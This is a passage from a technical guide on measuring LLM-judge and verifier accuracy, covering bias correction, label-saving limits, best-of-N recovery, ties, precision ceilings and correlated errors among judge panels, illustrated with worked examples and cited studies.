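The judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Applying Qwen's error rates to both models made the result far worse than no correction, and the interval was narrow despite the error. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, although it overstated the lead and its interval did not contain the true value. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so its verdicts gave every method little information about which of those answers were correct.

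The paper recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. In biology, the difference was clearly not zero, which was a warning against sharing a correction. In mathematics, the difference could have been zero, but the shared correction still failed. Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. A small difference in J therefore doesn't prove that sharing a correction is safe, especially when the models are close in accuracy.

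PPI++ has the same problem when only one model has labels. The weight λ that gives an unbiased estimate for the other model is then 1/J, which reduces the formula to Rogan–Gladen. The advantage of PPI++ in precision depends on having labels for each model.

### How many labels a verifier can save

A verifier is most likely to mislead when it judges models better than itself. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that it can even rank them in reverse. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and scores other models by how often they agree with it. Two stronger models both get those 80 right. Model A also gets 5 of the other 20, and model B gets 15. B is better, with 95 correct answers to A's 85. But a model loses a point each time it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, so the judge gives A 95 and B 85.

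Human labels can correct this bias, and the remaining question is how many labels the verifier makes unnecessary. Dorner and colleagues prove an upper limit for accept-or-reject verdicts. If ρ is the correlation between the verifier's verdicts and the human ones, then no unbiased method that uses a random sample of labels can make them worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, however many verdicts the verifier adds. For the batch in the running example, ρ² is 0.30 and the limit is 1.43. The 200 labels are worth at most 287, which is the improvement that PPI++ achieved in the comparison above.

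High agreement doesn't guarantee that a verifier will save any human labels. If 95% of summaries are acceptable and a verifier accepts 95% of them at random, it agrees with the readers about 90% of the time. But its verdicts are unrelated to quality, so ρ is zero and using it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is about judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. If a judge agrees with human labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the labels.

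Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge misjudges 10 of the 100. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, ρ² is 0.44 and the labels are worth 1.8 times their number. If the judge rejects only five of the wrong answers and five right ones, the labels are worth 1.25 times their number.

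The researchers calculated the limit for real judges on MT-Bench and MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark. It stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of two when it judged a model 5% less accurate than itself, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The proof doesn't require the judge to be a language model, so it also applies to crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

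The limit is looser when judging is easier than doing the work. If a verifier makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the human labels can be worth up to four times as many. This may sometimes be true of paper summaries, if the verifier has the paper. A team can check by calculating ρ from its own labelled set before deciding how much human reading to give up.

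## Testing the choice among candidates for the same request

Error rates and corrected averages describe how a verifier does across a whole batch. In best-of-N, the verifier has to find the best of several summaries of one paper, and a verifier that agrees well with readers across many papers may still be bad at this. Here is an invented example with two papers and three summaries of each:

| Paper | Summary | Readers' score | Verifier's score |
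|---|---|---:|---:|
| Drug trial | A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| | B | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| | C | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Number theory | D | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| | E | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | F | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The verifier gives its highest score to the worst summary of each paper, even though the correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.81, which most teams would consider strong agreement. Its scores reflect only that the summaries of the drug trial are better than those of the number theory paper, which doesn't help in choosing among summaries of the same paper.

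### Request averages and deviations

A verifier's score for candidate j of request i has two parts:

$$s_{ij} = \bar s_i + d_{ij}$$

Here s̄ᵢ is the average score of all the candidates for that request, and dᵢⱼ is the candidate's deviation from that average. For Summary C, the request's average is 0.8 and the deviation is +0.1. All candidates for a request share the same average, so the candidate with the highest score also has the highest deviation. Adding 0.3 to every score for the number theory paper would change the overall correlation but not which candidate is chosen.

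The overall correlation mixes agreement about averages with agreement about deviations:

$$r = \sqrt{b_v b_h}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-b_v)(1-b_h)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

where b is the share of the variation in scores that lies between requests, for the verifier (v) and for the human readers (h). In the example, both shares are 0.90. The averages agree perfectly and the deviations are exactly reversed, so r is 0.90 − 0.10, or about 0.81 before rounding.

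This happens with real data too. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) compared 26 automatic metrics with experts' ratings of English-to-German translations. One metric used only the English text, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score. It still had an overall correlation of 0.26 with the experts' ratings and ranked 13th, well ahead of BLEU, a standard word-overlap metric, at 0.15. Its correlation within passages was zero. The metric had presumably learned which passages are hard to translate.

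The overall correlation can also make a verifier look worse than it is. In HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot responses, the average human rating hardly varies from one request to another. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that differences between requests accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores. Score differences between requests that the human ratings don't share only add noise to the overall correlation. If half of the variation in a verifier's scores lies between requests and none of the variation in human ratings does, a within-request correlation of 0.60 becomes an overall correlation of 0.42.

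### Recovery on 5,000 requests

In March 2026, Eddie Landesberg published a test of how much this matters for best-of-N. It used 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena with four candidates each. The judge, which he identifies as a GPT-5 snapshot from August 2025, scored each candidate separately from 0 to 100 without writing a critique. He used stored reference scores as the measure of each candidate's quality.

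His main measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{V_{\text{judge}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

Each V is the average reference score of the chosen candidates when they are chosen by the judge, at random, or by highest reference score. A recovery of 0 means that the judge did only as well as random choice, 1 means that it always chose the best candidate, and a negative value means that it did worse than random choice.

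*Top-choice accuracy* is the share of requests for which the judge picks the best candidate. Picking at random from four candidates gives 25%. Every mistake counts equally, however small the difference in quality. If four candidates have reference scores of 0.90, 0.89, 0.60 and 0.50, picking the second counts as a failure, although it achieves 94% of the possible gain over a random pick.

| Measure | Result |
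|---|---:|
| Overall correlation with the reference scores | 0.47 |
| Within-request correlation | 0.27 |
| Pairs of candidates with tied scores | about 67% |
| Top-choice accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

The judge achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain, even though its overall correlation of 0.47 looks respectable for open-ended answers. In this data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores lay between requests. By the formula for the overall correlation, agreement about which candidate was better therefore contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. A judge whose scores matched every request's average perfectly but varied at random among that request's candidates would have had a correlation of 0.77 and achieved none of the possible gain.

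The within-request correlation is a better guide. Landesberg shows that if the scores follow a normal distribution and never tie, recovery equals this correlation, however many candidates there are. Recovery would then have been 27%. The actual figure was lower, which he attributes to ties and to scores that don't fit the idealised model.

He also suggests that best-of-4 becomes worthwhile at a within-request correlation of about 0.4, which he links to 50% recovery. This threshold is doubtful. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.17 is enough to recover 25%, but the judge in his main test had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%. In two smaller tests on other datasets, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.62, but the recoveries were 87% (with four candidates) and 50% (with two). A team should measure recovery directly instead of inferring it from a correlation.

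### Ties

When several candidates tie for the highest score, best-of-N has to pick one of them at random. Landesberg gives the example of four candidates with reference scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the expected reference score of the pick is the average of the four, about 0.74, the same as picking without a judge. Picking the best candidate would have raised it by 0.16.

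His judge could give any whole-number score up to 100 but used only about 20 different ones. In a sample of 500 requests, 99% had at least two candidates tied for first place, so nearly every choice was partly random.

Such ties are common. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) reports that, for various models, about half of pointwise judgements of code on a scale from 1 to 5 ended in ties. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate each response ten times from 0 to 4. Even after the ten ratings were averaged, Sonnet's scores tied on 27% of the pairs of responses to the same request, and Haiku's tied on 36%.

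Ties are most frequent among similar candidates, which best-of-N usually has to choose between. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed a small public sample of responses scored by GPT-4.1 nano, using GPT-5's scores as the reference. GPT-4.1 nano gave 61% of one set of responses a score of exactly 0.85. When it scored 49 pairs of responses to the same request, it gave both responses the same score in 23 pairs and ranked 22 of the other 26 (85%) in the same order as GPT-5.

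Of those 26 pairs, 18 included a deliberately unhelpful response, and the judge got all 18 right. On the other eight, it was right four times, as often as guessing would be. Eight pairs are too few to prove much. Sood concludes that such judges are useful for comparing responses even if their scores mean little as absolute measurements, but the 85% is clearly little evidence of how well they choose between two reasonable responses.

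### Does comparing candidates directly help?

A judge that compares two candidates side by side rarely has to declare a tie. Landesberg tested this on about 7,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same request. In the pairwise version, the judge saw both responses and had to choose one unless they were "truly indistinguishable".

| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
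| Recovery (best-of-2) | 21.1% | 61.2% |

If every pair had the same gap in quality, these recoveries would mean that the judge chose the better response 61% of the time with separate scores and 81% of the time with direct comparison. The improvement is large, but some of the pairs are easy controls, which raise such figures. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to his main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart.

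The evidence for best-of-4 is mixed. In an exploratory analysis, Landesberg ranked candidates by their wins in whatever pairwise comparisons were available, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. However, only 0.02% of the requests, about one in 5,000, had all six comparisons. When he ran all six comparisons for every request in a smaller test, pairwise judging did worse than separate scores:

| Judge | Requests | Recovery, pointwise | Recovery, pairwise |
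|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The pairwise version also used at least twice as many tokens. With so few requests, either difference could be due to chance, but the results are no reason to expect the large gain from best-of-2 to carry over.

One explanation is that a forced choice can replace a tie with a guess. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes this pattern in two small OpenAI models. When the models scored two responses separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. When asked to compare the responses directly, they picked a winner, but often picked a different one when asked again. A low tie rate therefore doesn't show that a judge can tell the candidates apart.

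Averaging repeated scores has the same limitation. In Landesberg's sample of 500 requests, averaging five scores per candidate reduced the share of requests with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points.

Pairwise judging sometimes matches human ratings better than scoring each candidate separately. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compared models' judgements with human ratings of 1,000 robot examples. The best model's rank correlation with people was 0.55 for pairwise judgements and 0.42 for separate scores, and the other models also did better with pairs. A team can check which method suits its summaries by running both on the same labelled candidates, with each pair judged in both orders.

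### Other judges and other tasks

Landesberg repeated his main test with five judges on 500 requests:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-request correlation | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

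The overall correlation was higher than the within-request correlation for every judge. But it ranked the five judges exactly by recovery, while the within-request correlation got the order slightly wrong. In this test, a team that compared judges by overall correlation would still have picked the best one, and would have been wrong only about how much that judge could improve its results.

Correcting the scores can widen the gap between the two measures. An isotonic correction raised the five judges' overall correlation by about 23% on average, but recovery stayed almost the same because this kind of correction preserves the order of the scores. Adding response length to the correction raised recovery by 2.6 percentage points, mostly by breaking ties, but the corrected scores then put pairs of candidates in the right order less often.

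The gap between the overall correlation (0.38) and the within-request correlation (0.30) was smaller on a set of 512 maths problems with 32 candidate answers each. This fits the explanation, because only 30% of the variation in correctness was between problems. Recovery was still only about 30%.

### What the reference scores leave uncertain

Landesberg's results depend on the reference scores, which he took as given and which people may not have produced. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, which he wrote with Manjari Narayan, appears to have used the same requests and responses, and its reference scores came from an August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5. If the new study reused those scores, it measured agreement with a language model instead of with people. That might help explain why GPT-5.2, a closely related model, did so much better than the other judges.

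It would also make the main result puzzling, since the judge and the source of the reference scores would be the same model. GPT-5's recovery of 79.8% in the small pairwise test is hard to reconcile with 21.0% in the main one. A weaker model may have produced the judge's scores in the main test, as GPT-4.1 nano did in the earlier study. Whatever the explanation, the 21% is poor evidence about GPT-5 in particular. A high overall correlation can mislead for arithmetic reasons, whichever model was the judge.

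The candidates also differ from those in ordinary best-of-N, where one model answers the same request several times. If they are the ones from the earlier study, two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Repeated answers from one model may be more alike and harder to rank. Landesberg ran a pilot with such answers, using 24 requests and four answers to each. The overall correlation was 0.70, but the within-request correlation was 0.29 and recovery only 2.2%. The pilot is too small to give reliable figures, but it is a reason to test a verifier on the kind of candidates it will choose from.

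### Choosing across requests

The verifier's average score for each request does matter when a team selects from a pool that covers many requests. Suppose the team has four summaries of each of 500 papers and wants to keep the best 30% of all 2,000 as training examples. A verifier that scores every summary of one paper too high can put all four in the selection ahead of better summaries of other papers.

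Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this kind of selection on HelpSteer, an earlier set of responses that people rated from 0 to 4. They subtracted from each response's score the average score of other responses to the same request, which left the order within each request unchanged. The average human rating of the selected 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six of their main reward models, because the request averages had contained useful information about quality.

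They also trained reward models with and without information about each request's average rating. Without this information, the larger model was slightly better at ordering responses to the same request (76.1% of pairs correct, compared with 75.3%), but the responses it selected across requests had ratings 0.12 points lower. A team that uses one verifier for both tasks needs to test it on both.

### How to set up a selection test

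A test of best-of-N needs readers' scores for every candidate of each request. This invented table shows the layout for two papers:

| Paper | Summary | Readers' score | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | D | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | A | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | C | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | D | 0.4 | 0.3 |

For paper 1, A and B tie for first place, so the expected quality of the verifier's choice is the average of 0.9 and 0.6, or 0.75. For paper 2, the verifier picks B, with a quality of 0.50. Its choices average 0.625. Random choice would average 0.575 and perfect choice 0.80, so recovery is

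$$\frac{0.625 - 0.575}{0.80 - 0.575} = 0.22$$

Two of the 12 pairs of summaries tie. Top-choice accuracy is 25%, because the tie on paper 1 counts as half a success and the choice on paper 2 is wrong. Averaging over tied candidates is safer than letting a program take the first one in the file, which would make the result depend on the order of the rows.

Each paper should have as many summaries as the verifier will choose from. The same readers should score all the summaries of a paper, because a strict reader and a lenient one would give different scores to equally good summaries. They also need a graded scale. With only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as labels, the test can't show whether the verifier finds the best of three acceptable summaries.

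Readers' errors can also lower the measured recovery. If four summaries are equally good, a single reader will still tend to score one higher than the rest, and the test will count that difference as a gain the verifier missed. To reduce this problem, one group of readers can pick the best summary of each paper and another group can score the summaries used in all three averages.

Precision depends more on the number of papers than on the number of summaries. With 5,000 requests, Landesberg's 95% interval for recovery ran from 18.8% to 23.2%. With 100 requests and similar data, it would be about seven times as wide, or roughly plus or minus 16 percentage points. A team with 400 labels may therefore learn only whether its verifier is much better than chance. The team should calculate the interval by resampling whole papers, because summaries of the same paper are not independent.

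Public benchmarks can help narrow the choice of verifiers before this test. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between the benchmark scores of 113 reward models and their best-of-N results on seven sets of tasks. The correlation was weaker for tasks about following precise instructions and for a set of factual questions, so a high benchmark score doesn't replace a test on the team's own summaries.

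A selection test report should give the average quality of the candidates chosen at random, by the verifier and by perfect choice, along with recovery and its interval. If random choice already averages 0.88 and perfect choice 0.90, even full recovery gains only 0.02, which hardly justifies running the verifier. Top-choice accuracy, the within-request correlation and the tie rate help explain a poor result. If there are many ties, finer scores or direct comparisons may help. A low correlation with few ties suggests that the verifier can't distinguish better candidates from worse ones. Results on easy control pairs belong in a separate row so that they don't inflate the figures for the choices the verifier will be used for.

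## How verifier errors limit best-of-N

If a verifier chooses poorly among four summaries, a team might generate 16 instead. That makes it more likely that at least one is acceptable, but it also gives the verifier more chances to accept a bad one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for the combined effect, in which the success rate levels off well below 100% as the number of candidates grows.

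### The success formula

Suppose a model generates N summaries of a paper, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the user receives one of the accepted summaries at random. If the verifier rejects them all, the user receives nothing, which counts as a failure.

Write p for the share of summaries that are acceptable (θ in the formulas for correcting a batch), t for the true-accept rate and f for the false-accept rate. For any one summary, let a be the probability that it is acceptable and the verifier accepts it, and s the probability that the verifier accepts it at all:

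$$a = tp, \qquad s = a + f(1-p)$$

The verifier rejects all N summaries with probability (1 − s)^N. If it accepts at least one, a random choice among the accepted summaries is acceptable with probability a/s, however many there are. The probability of success is therefore

$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1 - (1-s)^N\right)$$

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so the success rate approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*. In the running example, where 30% of summaries are acceptable, a is 0.27 and s is 0.48, so the ceiling is 56%.

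The table compares this verifier with two others. The stricter one accepts 70% of acceptable summaries and 10% of unacceptable ones, and has the same kappa on a balanced set.

| Summaries per paper (N) | At least one is acceptable | Running example (t = 0.9, f = 0.3) | Stricter (t = 0.7, f = 0.1) | Fewer false accepts (t = 0.9, f = 0.05) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 21% | 27% |
| 2 | 51% | 41% | 36% | 46% |
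| 4 | 76% | 52% | 55% | 68% |
| 8 | 94% | 56% | 70% | 84% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 56% | 75% | 88% |
| No limit | 100% | 56% | 75% | 89% |

With the original verifier, sampling more than four summaries barely improves the result. At N = 16, at least one summary is almost always acceptable, but the user receives an acceptable one only 56% of the time. Cutting the false-accept rate to 0.05 raises the ceiling on that percentage to 89%, while raising the true-accept rate to 1.0 would raise it only to 59%.

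The stricter verifier does worse with up to three summaries, because it often rejects them all, but better with four or more. Iyengar found the same pattern with a language model that checked an agent's fixes for real software problems. With one attempt per problem, 32.5% of the fixes worked, but only 25.1% both worked and passed the verifier at a cut-off of 0.5. It was best to use no verifier with one attempt, a lenient cut-off with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

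A team can also generate summaries one at a time and stop at the first one the verifier accepts. This method has the same ceiling. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) show in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that it takes 1/s attempts on average, which is about two summaries for the original verifier and between three and four for the stricter one.

Another option is to take the most common answer instead of using a verifier. However, on MATH, a set of competition problems, Iyengar reports that voting levelled off near 43% for one older model, although 98% of the problems had a correct answer among the samples. Voting also requires matching answers, and summaries almost never match. Even short answers can split the vote if several are valid. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) examined 576 sets of answers to questions about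 cause and effect, where each set contained at least one valid answer. In 226 sets, the most common answer was invalid.

### Easy and hard papers

The table assumes that every paper is equally hard to summarise. In practice a model may do well on most papers and fail repeatedly on a few. In Iyengar's data, Llama 3 8B, an older model, solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer for 96% of them, but the actual figure was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

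Variation like this also lowers the ceiling. Suppose 55% of the summaries are acceptable for half the papers and 5% for the other half, so the average is still 30%. With the running example's error rates, the ceiling is 79% for the easy papers and 14% for the hard ones, which averages to 46%, ten points lower than before.

If a bad summary does real harm, extra attempts can make things worse. Suppose the team stops at the first accepted summary for each paper. Easy papers tend to get one early, so later attempts are mostly at hard papers. Of the summaries accepted on the first attempt, 56% are acceptable, but the share falls to 47% on the second attempt and 38% on the third. If a bad summary does as much harm as a good one does good, the team should stop after one attempt, even if generating summaries is free.

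Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming tasks. Models wrote programs until one passed a basic set of tests, and a more thorough set then checked whether it was correct. When the penalty for a faulty program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, and with larger penalties it could be zero.

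### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N usually keeps the candidate with the highest score, which uses more information than accept-or-reject verdicts. Iyengar gives a formula for this too. Sort the scores into bins, and write R_b for the share of candidates that fall in bin b or a lower one, and π_b for the share of candidates in bin b that are acceptable. All N candidates fall in bin b or lower with probability R_b^N, so

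$$P_N = \sum_b \left(R_b^N - R_{b-1}^N\right)\pi_b$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that b is the highest bin containing any candidate. The formula assumes a random choice among candidates in the same bin.

As N grows, at least one candidate almost always scores in the top bin, so the chance of choosing an acceptable candidate approaches the share of acceptable candidates in that bin. In the running example, the top bin has an average score of 0.95, and 71% of its summaries are acceptable when 30% of all summaries are. Choosing the highest-scoring summary therefore succeeds at most 71% of the time, compared with 56% for choosing at random among the summaries the verifier accepts.

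The team could reach the same ceiling by accepting only summaries in the top bin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *ROC-n-reroll*, using the *ROC curve*, which plots the true-accept rate against the false-accept rate as the cut-off changes. The strictest cut-offs lie near the origin, and the slope of the curve there determines the limit for both methods. The top bin contains 68% of the acceptable summaries and 12% of the unacceptable ones, so the slope is 0.68/0.12 = 5.7. Replacing t/f with this ratio gives the 71%.

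#### A few misleading top scores

The ceiling can therefore depend on a few candidates. Suppose that ten of the 80 labelled summaries in the top bin score 0.99, and only four of those ten are acceptable, perhaps because the other six are polished summaries with invented results. The remaining 70 score about 0.94, and 64 of them are acceptable. The bin still has 68 acceptable summaries, so the verifier's error rates and kappa at a cut-off of 0.5 do not change.

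| Summaries per paper (N) | Success, original scores | Success, ten misleading top scores |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% | 44% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% |
| 8 | 68% | 57% |
| 16 | 71% | 47% |
| 64 | 71% | 24% |
| No limit | 71% | 22% |

The verifiers look almost equally good when there are only two summaries per paper to choose from. With 64 summaries per paper, one verifier is three times as successful as the other, which now does worse than a random choice.

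Dorner and colleagues prove that this uncertainty is unavoidable. Results for small N depend mostly on how the verifier treats low-scoring candidates, and results for large N on how it treats the highest-scoring ones. A verifier's results up to some N are generally compatible with accuracy never improving further or eventually becoming perfect. In their test on one grade-school maths problem, verifiers with similar results at small N had very different results at large N.

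Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when success should fall. Best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Wrong answers can have a lower average score and still win, if their scores are more spread out. For scores that follow normal distributions, the highest wrong score catches up at roughly

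$$n^* = e^{d^2/2}, \qquad d = \frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}$$

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong. If correct answers score one point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1.0 for correct answers and 1.4 for wrong ones, n\* is about 23. This is a rough guide to where extra candidates start to do harm and not an exact optimum.

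The researchers then used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, and in some cases success rose with N and then fell. They also tried estimating n\* from unlabeled scores and stopping at that N, which improved results where success would otherwise have fallen. However, the method treats the higher-scoring group of answers as correct, and a team would have to check whether that holds for summaries.

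Whether choosing the highest-scoring answer works better than relying on accept-or-reject verdicts also depends on the task. Iyengar compared the two on answers from Llama 3.1 70B, using a published score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the answer with the highest combined score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that model judges had accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict.

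### Labelling the candidates that get picked

Agreement statistics average over all the labelled candidates, most of which best-of-N would never pick. A better check is to run the selection as planned and label the results. For example, the team could generate eight summaries for each of 100 papers, let the verifier choose one per paper, and have readers judge the 100 chosen summaries. If 71 are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 79%. Adding one random summary of each paper, without telling the readers which is which, shows how much the verifier has helped. (Measuring recovery still requires labels for all eight.)

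The same labels show whether the verifier's confidence in its picks is justified. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) drew separate reliability diagrams for the answers their verifiers chose from 64 candidates. A verifier that processed all the candidates together was better calibrated on its own picks than verifiers that scored each candidate alone. These were small classifiers for maths problems, so the result may not hold for verifiers that write critiques, but a separate diagram for the chosen answers is useful for any verifier.

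If the team uses a labelled set to choose between verifiers, its bad candidates need to resemble the ones the verifier will face. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compares two tests for choosing a verifier for statements about videos. One uses false statements that deny an event, and the other uses false statements whose content closely matches the true ones. The two tests favoured different verifiers. When each verifier then chose among five answers per video, the one favoured by the test with closely matched statements was right about 53% of the time, and the other about 48%.

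### Repeated calls and panels of judges

A team can also try to reduce false accepts by running the verifier several times, or using several models, and taking the majority verdict. This helps if the errors differ between calls. A false-accept rate of 30% could mean that the verifier accepts each bad summary 30% of the time, or that it accepts the same 30% of bad summaries every time, in which case repeating the call doesn't help.

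The table shows how nine calls would change the precision ceiling in the running example if the verifier accepts each good summary on 90% of calls. With one call, all three cases have a false-accept rate of 30% and a ceiling of 56%.

| How bad summaries fool the verifier | False-accept rate, nine calls | Ceiling, nine calls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each one on 30% of calls | 10% | 81% |
| 30% of them on every call, the rest never | 30% | 59% |
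| 40% of them on three-quarters of calls, the rest never | 38% | 53% |

In the last case, a majority vote makes a frequent mistake nearly certain. Iyengar proves that extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when they raise the false-accept rate by a larger factor than the true-accept rate. Here the ceiling falls, because the false-accept rate rises by a factor of 1.27 and the true-accept rate by a factor of 1.11.

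#### Eight judges on two benchmarks

Iyengar tested this with published verdicts from eight model judges on Llama 3.1 70B's answers. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Factor by which nine calls changed acceptance of wrong answers | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Factor by which nine calls changed acceptance of correct answers | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Average ceiling, one call | about 72% | 57% |
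| Average ceiling, nine calls | about 72% | 64% |
| Change in success, in points | −0.3 to +0.1 | +1.2 to +4.8 |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, so most further calls repeated the mistake. The judges' mistakes varied more on GPQA, where nine calls raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

A forecast from average error rates alone would have predicted the right direction for GPQA but about twice the actual gain or more. The averages hid how the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. Iyengar's forecast was within 0.2 points when it used each question's own rates from a labelled sample.

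Extra judge calls also use money that could pay for more candidates. When a judge call cost as much as generating an answer, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.8 points lower on GPQA than the best plan for the same budget. Always using one call scored 0.1 points lower than the best plan on MATH-500 and 2.6 points lower on GPQA.

#### Nine judges worth two votes

Choosing judges from different companies may not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking a summary's claims against a paper. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

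On this task, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. With the same adjustment as for several labelled summaries of one paper, the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

| Test set | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---:|---:|
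| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel had no real advantage over its best member on any test set. But identifying the best member requires human labels, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice for a team without them.

Judges from different companies shared nearly as many mistakes as judges from the same company. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46, which matters for verifiers that write critiques. Even when all nine judges agreed on an MNLI item, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong.

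Some of these items are ambiguous, so part of the 9% may reflect reasonable disagreement with the annotators. The tasks also involved classifying items rather than choosing among candidates. The figure of two votes may not apply to summaries, but a team can calculate its own figure by recording which judges were wrong on which summaries in a labelled set. If the result is close to 1, a second judge adds little.

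### A new generator needs a new test

A verifier's error rates depend on the model that writes the candidates. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the basic tests were more often wrong when weaker models had written them. This limits what a weak model can achieve through repeated attempts. If a strong model is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, and only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, the weak model can't match the strong model's accuracy however many programs it writes.

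Iyengar reanalysed this data and found something that seems to contradict it: stronger models' wrong programs passed the tests more often. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and the rank correlation with ability was 0.97 across 17 models. The two studies divide by different totals. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. An invented example shows how both findings can hold:

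| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct programs, all of which pass | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 45 | 30 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 5% | 30% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 31% | 3% |

A strong model's wrong programs are probably closer to being right, so a limited set of tests is less likely to catch them. The strong model still does better overall because it writes so few wrong programs.

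The same could happen when a team switches to a better summarising model. Suppose half of the new model's summaries are acceptable, up from 30%. If the verifier's error rates stayed the same, the precision ceiling would rise from 56% to 75%. But if the new model's mistakes were subtler and the verifier accepted half of its bad summaries, the ceiling would be only 64%. The team would have to label some of the new model's summaries to find this out.

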